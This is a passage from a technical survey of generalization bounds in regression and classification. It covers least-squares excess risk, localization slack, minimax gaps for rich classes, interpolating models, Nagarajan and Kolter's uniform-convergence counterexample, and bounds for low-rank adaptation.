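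For new inputs, Hu and Simchi-Levi assume that F contains f*, that the noise is bounded and independent of the inputs, and that the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants. They also require the Fourier coefficients of every function in F to be at most a constant times |k|^(−v) at frequency k, for some v above ½. Their proof uses this condition to bound ‖f − g‖² for all f and g in F by a multiple of ‖f − g‖_n² plus a term that vanishes as n grows.

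This comparison fails for v between ½ and 1, which is most of the range they concentrate on. The condition then allows arbitrarily narrow spikes of height 1, because the required constant shrinks with the spike's width. Let f equal 1 everywhere, and let g be zero except for very narrow spikes that reach 1 at each sample input. The two functions agree on the sample, but ‖f − g‖² is almost 1. The stated bound for new inputs is therefore false if F contains all functions that satisfy the condition. For v above 1, the condition excludes arbitrarily narrow spikes of a fixed height, so this counterexample does not apply.

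With d inputs, the theory requires v > d/2. Hu and Simchi-Levi show that common feed-forward networks and transformers satisfy the condition with v = 1, which is not enough for two or more inputs.

Their experiments cover four regression problems with simulated data.

| Model | True function | Noise | n | K | Noise scales tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | Sine curve, one input | Gaussian | 500 to 4,000 | 30 | 0.1 to 5 |
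| Random forest | Three steps, one input | Gaussian | 1,000 to 20,000 | 20 | 0.05 to 0.4 |
| Five-layer transformer | Five inputs, with a jump | Gaussian | 2,000 to 8,000 | 10 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Network with five hidden layers | Five inputs | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2,000 to 8,000 | 10 | 0.05 to 1 |

Each subsample contains n^0.6 observations, or √n for the random forest. In the sine example with n = 4,000, the 60 refits use 8,640 observations in total, about twice the original sample. Subsampling saves much more computation when n is very large.

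For a suitable ρ, the wild optimism was close to the true excess risk in all four problems. These comparisons leave out the remainder terms and use unbounded noise distributions, although the theory requires bounded noise. Hu and Simchi-Levi chose ρ by hand and list this as a limitation. In linear regression the wild optimism is proportional to ρ, so values of ρ from 0.1 to 5 give estimates that span a factor of 50, and one of them is likely to be close to the true excess risk.

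## How close are the bounds to the true error, and where do they fail?

A bound may look too large because it is loose, or because f̂ really has an error of that size while another estimator does better. A bound can also have the best possible rate and still exceed 1 at every realistic sample size. These problems have different causes, so we treat them separately. We start with least squares at fixed inputs, where theory can give both lower and upper bounds on the error.

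### The error of least squares from both sides

Let F be convex and contain f*, let the noise be Gaussian, and let Z(r) again be the largest noise term within distance r of f*. By the same expansion of squares as for the refit in the previous section, least squares minimizes half the squared distance from f to f* minus σ times the noise term of f. The distance r̂ = ‖f̂ − f*‖_n therefore maximizes

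σZ(r) − r²/2.

The peeling proof used only that this expression is not negative at r̂. *A new perspective on least squares under convex constraint* (Chatterjee, 2014) uses the whole equality. Let r_0 maximize σG_n(r) − r²/2, the same expression with Z(r) replaced by its mean G_n(r). Because F is convex, G_n is concave, so the value of σG_n(r) − r²/2 at any r is at least (r − r_0)²/2 below its maximum. The random fluctuations of σZ(r) near r_0 are only of order σr_0/√n, so r̂ typically lies within a constant times √(σr_0/√n) of r_0, provided r_0 is at least σ/√n.

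For linear functions with d coefficients, r_0 is σ/√n times the mean length of a d-dimensional standard normal vector. With d = 10, the mean length is 3.08, so r_0² = 9.5σ²/n. The exact expected squared error is 10σ²/n, and the peeled bound is 640σ²/n.

We can make the same comparison for richer classes. Suppose that G_n(r) = cr^γ with γ = 1 − α/2, the form that chaining suggests for entropy exponent α below 2. Setting the derivative of σG_n(r) − r²/2 to zero gives r_0^(2−γ) = γσc, while the critical radius satisfies δ_n^(2−γ) = 8σc. Hence δ_n² is (8/γ)^(2/(2−γ)) times r_0². This factor is 64 for α = 0, about 40 for α = 1 and about 180 for α = 1.9. The critical radius therefore has the right order for each fixed α below 2, but the factor grows as α approaches 2 and G_n flattens. Chaining adds further slack because it only bounds G_n from above.

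The error can also vary greatly within one class. Chatterjee considers linear regression in which the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most L, with a fixed ratio of coefficients to observations and only a few nonzero true coefficients. If L exceeds the true sum, the squared error is of order n^(−1/2), up to factors smaller than any power of n. If L equals the true sum, the error is at most of order (log n)/n. At n = 10,000 these are 0.01 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. If L is less than the true sum, the error does not shrink as n grows. The general bound for this class, of order L√((log d)/n), is therefore about right when L exceeds the true sum but far too large when L equals it. The theorem does not cover values of L chosen from the data.

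A simpler argument bounds how much r̂ varies from sample to sample. Least squares over a convex set is a projection onto that set, which never increases distances, so changing the noise vector from w to w′ changes r̂ by at most σ‖w − w′‖₂/√n. Van de Geer and Wainwright (2015) note in *On concentration for (regularized) empirical risk minimization* that Gaussian concentration therefore applies to r̂ itself. The probability that r̂ exceeds its mean by σ√(2t/n) is at most e^(−t), and the same bound holds for falling below the mean by that amount.

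The width of this interval does not depend on F. For monotone regression with σ = 1 and n = 1,000,000, the error r̂ is about 0.01, ignoring constants, and with t = 3 the deviation is 0.0024. So for rich classes, most of the slack in a peeled bound comes from overestimating the typical error rather than from allowing for unlucky samples. An analyst cannot turn this interval into a confidence interval, because the mean of r̂ depends on the unknown f*.

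The result also holds with any convex penalty. For other losses, van de Geer and Wainwright prove that the square root of the excess risk concentrates around a fixed value s_0. They assume bounded losses, the variance condition and enough curvature in the function that s_0 minimizes. The deviation is of order (s_0² (log n)/n)^(1/4) when s_0 is well above √((log n)/n).

### Exact constants and a penalty calibrated from data

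Saumard (2013), in *Optimal upper and lower bounds for the true and empirical excess risks*, studies D-dimensional linear spaces of functions, with random inputs and noise whose variance may depend on the input. If G(L) is the largest value of (P − P_n)(ℓ_f − ℓ_f0) over functions f in the space with excess risk exactly L, then the excess risk of f̂ is the L that maximizes G(L) − L. The maximum value is the empirical excess risk R_n(f0) − R_n(f̂).

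If F contains f* and the noise variance is constant, the function to maximize is close to

2σ√(LD/n) − L.

Its maximizer and its maximum are both σ²D/n, so the two excess risks agree to first order, with leading constant 1. Saumard's upper and lower bounds match in this way. To neglect the squared term (f − f0)² in the loss difference, he needs f̂ to approach f0 at every input, not only on average. He proves this for histograms and piecewise polynomials on sufficiently regular partitions, where the largest pointwise difference is of order √(D(log n)/n).

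This equality supports Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart's slope heuristic for model selection. Adding a coefficient lowers the training error by about σ²/n just by fitting noise. If the penalty per coefficient is smaller than this, the procedure selects the largest models. To predict error on new data, the penalty must be the sum of the two excess risks, or 2σ²/n per coefficient. The analyst therefore raises the penalty until the selected dimension suddenly drops, and then doubles it. This method estimates the penalty's constant from the data, whereas the local Rademacher penalty overstated it by many orders of magnitude.

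### Classes with entropy exponent above 2

The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error over F that any estimator can achieve. For Gaussian noise and under mild conditions, it is of order ε*², where ε* solves log N(ε) = nε²/σ². If the entropy log N(ε) is of order ε^(−α), the minimax rate is of order n^(−2/(2+α)) for every α > 0.

Least squares has the same rate for α below 2. Above 2, Dudley's integral diverges at zero, so we stop the chain at a scale ε. Ignoring constants, the bound on G_n is then

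ε + ε^(1−α/2)/√n.

The two terms balance at ε = n^(−1/α), which gives a bound of the same order on the squared error. Neither term depends on the radius δ, so localization does not improve the bound. For α = 4, the bound is of order n^(−1/4), while the best possible rate is n^(−1/3). At n = 1,000,000, these are 0.032 and 0.01.

According to Han (2018), in *Topics on Least Squares Estimation*, Birgé and Massart proved this guarantee in 1993 and showed that it cannot be improved using entropy alone, so the gap is not just a weakness of chaining. Their example is a specially built set of functions of one variable with smoothness below ½.

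*On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur and Rakhlin, 2021) shows that for a convex class of functions between −1 and 1, with σ = 1, the expected squared error at every f* lies between about W²/64 and 2W, where the global complexity W is G_n over the whole class. Chatterjee's formula explains both bounds. For the upper bound, r_0²/2 ≤ G_n(r_0) ≤ W, so r_0² ≤ 2W. For the lower bound, G_n is concave with slope r_0 at r_0, and no two functions are more than 2 apart, so W ≤ G_n(r_0) + 2r_0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives G_n(r_0) ≤ r_0, so r_0 ≥ W/3.

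Convex regression reaches both ends of the range. For convex functions of d variables with bounded slopes, α = d/2, and for d ≥ 5 the complexity W is of order n^(−2/d). The table gives the squared errors at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Variables d | α | Least squares, worst f* | Best possible worst case | Least squares, f* with a few linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
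| 3 | 1.5 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

With five or more variables, least squares is suboptimal in the worst case. But when f* is simple, least squares achieves an error well below the minimax rate, without requiring advance knowledge that f* is simple.

### Structure that closes the gap

For some classes with α above 2, W is small enough that least squares is still optimal. Han proves this for indicator functions of sets. Two indicators at distance u in norm differ on a set of probability u². If we enclose each set between a smaller and a larger one, stopping the chain at scale u adds about u² to the bound instead of u. Balancing u² against u^(1−α/2)/√n gives u² = n^(−2/(2+α)), which is the best possible rate.

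*Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) applies this idea to classification and to functions that increase in each of d variables, for which α exceeds 2 once d ≥ 3. An increasing function with values between 0 and 1 is an average of the indicators of the sets where it exceeds each level, so the largest noise term over all such functions is the same as over the indicators. Convex functions have no comparable reduction to sets, and you could not tell this difference from their entropy exponent alone.

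### Bias, not variance

Chatterjee gives a convex class in which we can see what goes wrong. Let σ = 1, and let F contain the functions with values

f(x_i) = a n^(−1/4) + aθ_i n^(−1/2),

where a lies between 0 and 1 and each θ_i between −1 and 1. Suppose that f* = 0. Giving each θ_i the sign of the noise w_i fits the noise best, but only a positive a gives the θ_i any effect, and it also raises every value by a n^(−1/4). The noise term is then about 0.8a/√n and half the squared distance about a²/(2√n), so least squares picks a close to 0.8 on most samples. Its squared error is about 0.64/√n, or 0.0064 at n = 10,000. Predicting the average response at every input has an expected squared error of at most 2/n = 0.0002 for every f* in F.

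Nearly all the error of least squares here is bias, since f̂ is too high by about the same amount each time and its variance is only about 0.0002. Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove more generally that for fixed inputs, Gaussian noise and a convex class, the variance of least squares never exceeds the minimax rate by more than a constant factor. Any worse rate must therefore come from bias.

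Take σ = 1 and cover F with N balls of radius ε*, where log N = nε*². At least one ball contains f̂ with probability 1/N = exp(−nε*²) or more. Let g be the centre of that ball. The distance ‖f̂ − g‖_n concentrates just as r̂ does, so it falls at least s below its mean with probability at most exp(−ns²/2). Its mean is therefore at most (1 + √2)ε*. The variance of f̂ is at most the expected squared distance to g, which is at most 5.9ε*² + 1/n.

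The bias also cannot be large at every f*. The map from f* to the mean of f̂ is continuous and stays inside F, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some f* equals the mean of its own estimator. At that f*, the bias is zero and the error is at most of the minimax order. Chatterjee had proved the stronger result that, for any other estimator, there is some f* at which the error of least squares is at most a universal constant times that estimator's error. Kur and colleagues give a constant of about 1,000, down from 165,000 in an earlier explicit proof. This guarantee is weak in practice, and the error can still be much larger at the f* an analyst actually faces.

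*Some facts about the optimality of the LSE* (Prasadan and Neykov, 2024) characterizes the convex sets on which least squares is minimax optimal. Roughly, the local complexity must not change too fast as its centre moves through F. At the minimax radius δ, the complexities around f and g may differ by at most a constant times δ‖f − g‖_n/σ. If they differ by more, the noise can pull f̂ toward the more complex part of the class. Linear spaces satisfy this condition, as do sets of coefficient vectors with a bounded sum of absolute values or of squares. Sets with a bounded sum of pth powers of the absolute values, for p strictly between 1 and 2, can fail it. For increasing functions of several variables, whether the condition holds depends on the noise level.

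For random inputs, the variance result also requires the empirical and population norms to agree down to the minimax rate. The bias can be large even when the variance is small. Kur and colleagues describe a class in which functions that are close on the sample are also close in the population norm, and the variance has the minimax rate, yet the bias does not shrink to zero as n grows. Least squares can also perform poorly over finite-dimensional classes. *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* (2020) constructs bounded data for which least squares over linear functions in d dimensions, with a limit on the coefficients, has √d times the excess risk of a nonlinear predictor. This class is convex and satisfies the variance condition, so these two properties do not guarantee that least squares has the best rate in d or is the best method.

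### Functions that fit the noise exactly

Suppose F can match any responses at the n inputs, as a large neural network often can. Then for every noise vector, some function at distance r from f* has an error proportional to the noise, so Z(r) = r‖w‖_n and G_n(r) is close to r. The condition σG_n(δ) ≤ δ²/8 gives δ_n of about 8σ at every sample size, so the bound on the squared error stays at about 64σ².

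The bound is correct up to a constant factor at the sample's own inputs, where the squared error is the average squared noise. The error at new inputs may be much smaller, because f̂ may differ from f* only in narrow spikes around the sample points. The comparison of empirical and population norms fails for such functions, so a bound that relies on the empirical norm cannot show that this error is small.

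In classification, the same problem appears in the Rademacher complexity. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2017) in which networks used in practice easily fitted random data. If a class can produce any pattern of errors, it can make errors exactly where the random sign is +1, so its complexity is ½. The global bound R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2ℜ then adds 1 to the training error. Keeping only classifiers with training error at most b, for b below ½, reduces the complexity to b. But a local bound multiplies the complexity by a constant above 1, so the product exceeds b for every b below ½, and localization cannot bring the fixed point below ½.

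For random inputs, a bounded convex class and large n, Kur and Rakhlin show that the expected squared error of least squares is at least a constant times the smaller of W² and t². Here t is the radius of the largest population-norm ball around f* whose complexity is at most a small fixed fraction of W. So the error can be much smaller than W² only if a tiny neighbourhood of f* is almost as complex as the whole class. Functions with narrow spikes form such a neighbourhood.

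### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that discarding every function that training never produces can fail to make the bound useful, even for a linear classifier.

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has two parts. The first is 2yu, for a fixed vector u with squared length 1/n, so it reveals the label. The second is a noise vector of D independent normal coordinates with variance 32/D, which carries no information about the label. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y times the score, where the score is the weighted sum of the inputs. The weights become 2nu on the first part and, on the second, the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

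The classifier gets a new point right if y times its score is positive. This product equals 4 plus a random term with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). With D = 1,024n, the standard deviation is about 1 and the error rate is about 0.00003. At a training point, the weights contain that point's own noise vector, which raises the product by about 32, to about 36. If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set and keep the weights, the products become about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of these points wrong.

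A two-sided uniform bound limits the largest absolute difference between true and training error. Any such bound is uninformative here because the reversed sample has the same distribution as the original. Suppose an analyst may discard one set of samples, the same for every classifier, with total probability δ ≤ ¼, and keeps only the classifiers trained on the remaining samples. Some sample and its reversed version both remain. The classifier trained on that sample has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed version, so the uniform bound is close to 1.

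Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to separate points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly like n^(−1/2). Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, the test error fell like n^(−0.43) while two published bounds grew at least like n^(0.68). Those networks used a batch size of 1, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

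The proof does not rule out a one-sided bound. In the linear example, the true error exceeds the training error by at most a tiny amount. The excess-risk bounds derived by peeling are also one-sided, but their proofs use symmetrization. Reversing all the random signs leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so the same complexity must also cover deviations in the other direction, and the complexity stays large here.

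The result also concerns training without explicit regularization, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that uniform convergence might still work with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The construction does not contradict the theorem that classification is learnable only if uniform convergence holds because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* points out, that theorem covers learnability in general, while the construction concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

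### Two ways around the construction

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) compares the trained classifier with a surrogate from a class with a small uniform bound. It builds surrogates by removing noise or averaging over part of the randomness, then bounds the trained classifier's risk through the surrogate's. In the linear example, an obvious surrogate sets the weights on the D noise coordinates to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this classifier and objected that its bound does not explain why the original one works. They are right that uniform convergence alone does not explain this; the explanation also needs a bound on the effect of the noise weights on a new input. That bound is easy to get here because a new input is independent of those weights. In a deep network, we can't identify which part of the weights is noise just by inspecting them.

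*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) still uses uniform convergence, but only over functions that fit the training data exactly. For linear regression with Gaussian data, it bounds the error of all such functions in a class using the class's Gaussian width, the expected largest correlation between a member of the class and a Gaussian vector. The bound is tight enough to recover known conditions under which the exact fit with the smallest norm approaches the best possible error despite noisy responses. Restricting the bound to exact fits is also a form of localization, by training error instead of distance. The proof requires Gaussian data, so it does not carry over directly to trained networks.

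### Recent bounds for restricted networks

Bounds based on parameter counts are uninformative for large networks at realistic sample sizes. Wu and Yang quote estimates that put the VC dimension of a network with N parameters and M layers between the orders NM log(N/M) and NM log N. For a billion parameters and 100 layers, the lower estimate is 1.6 trillion, ignoring constants, and the sample size n would have to exceed this before a VC bound fell below 1.

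*New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* studies networks fitted with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a threshold. For every large enough threshold, the error bound depends on the confidence level as it would under Gaussian noise, even if the noise variance is infinite. An earlier analysis proved this only for thresholds well below a certain power of n. These results are about controlling extreme responses and don't explain why a network that fits all its training noise can predict well.

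Low-rank adaptation restricts fine-tuning to a smaller class. It freezes a pretrained d × d weight matrix and adds the product of a d × r and an r × d matrix, so training changes only 2rd numbers. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) uses local Rademacher complexity to bound the excess risk by a constant times rd(log n)/n. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, training finds an exact minimizer, the best weight change has rank at most r, and the risk grows quadratically around that change.

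For d = 4,096, r = 8 and n = 10,000, rd/n is 3.3, so the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1 even without its constant. The theorem's constant is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times factors that depend on the problem. If those factors are 1, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 26 billion.

The paper also states a lower bound of order rd/n for every estimator limited to rank r, even when the best change has a smaller rank r*. This conflicts with another of its theorems, which gives an estimator limited to rank r an error of order r*·d/n, up to logarithms. The lower bound can therefore hold only when r is close to r*. In 168 fine-tuning runs on three pairs of a small language model and a task, the validation loss first fell and then rose as r increased. The rise was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. It agrees with the predicted direction but does not test the size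 of the bound.
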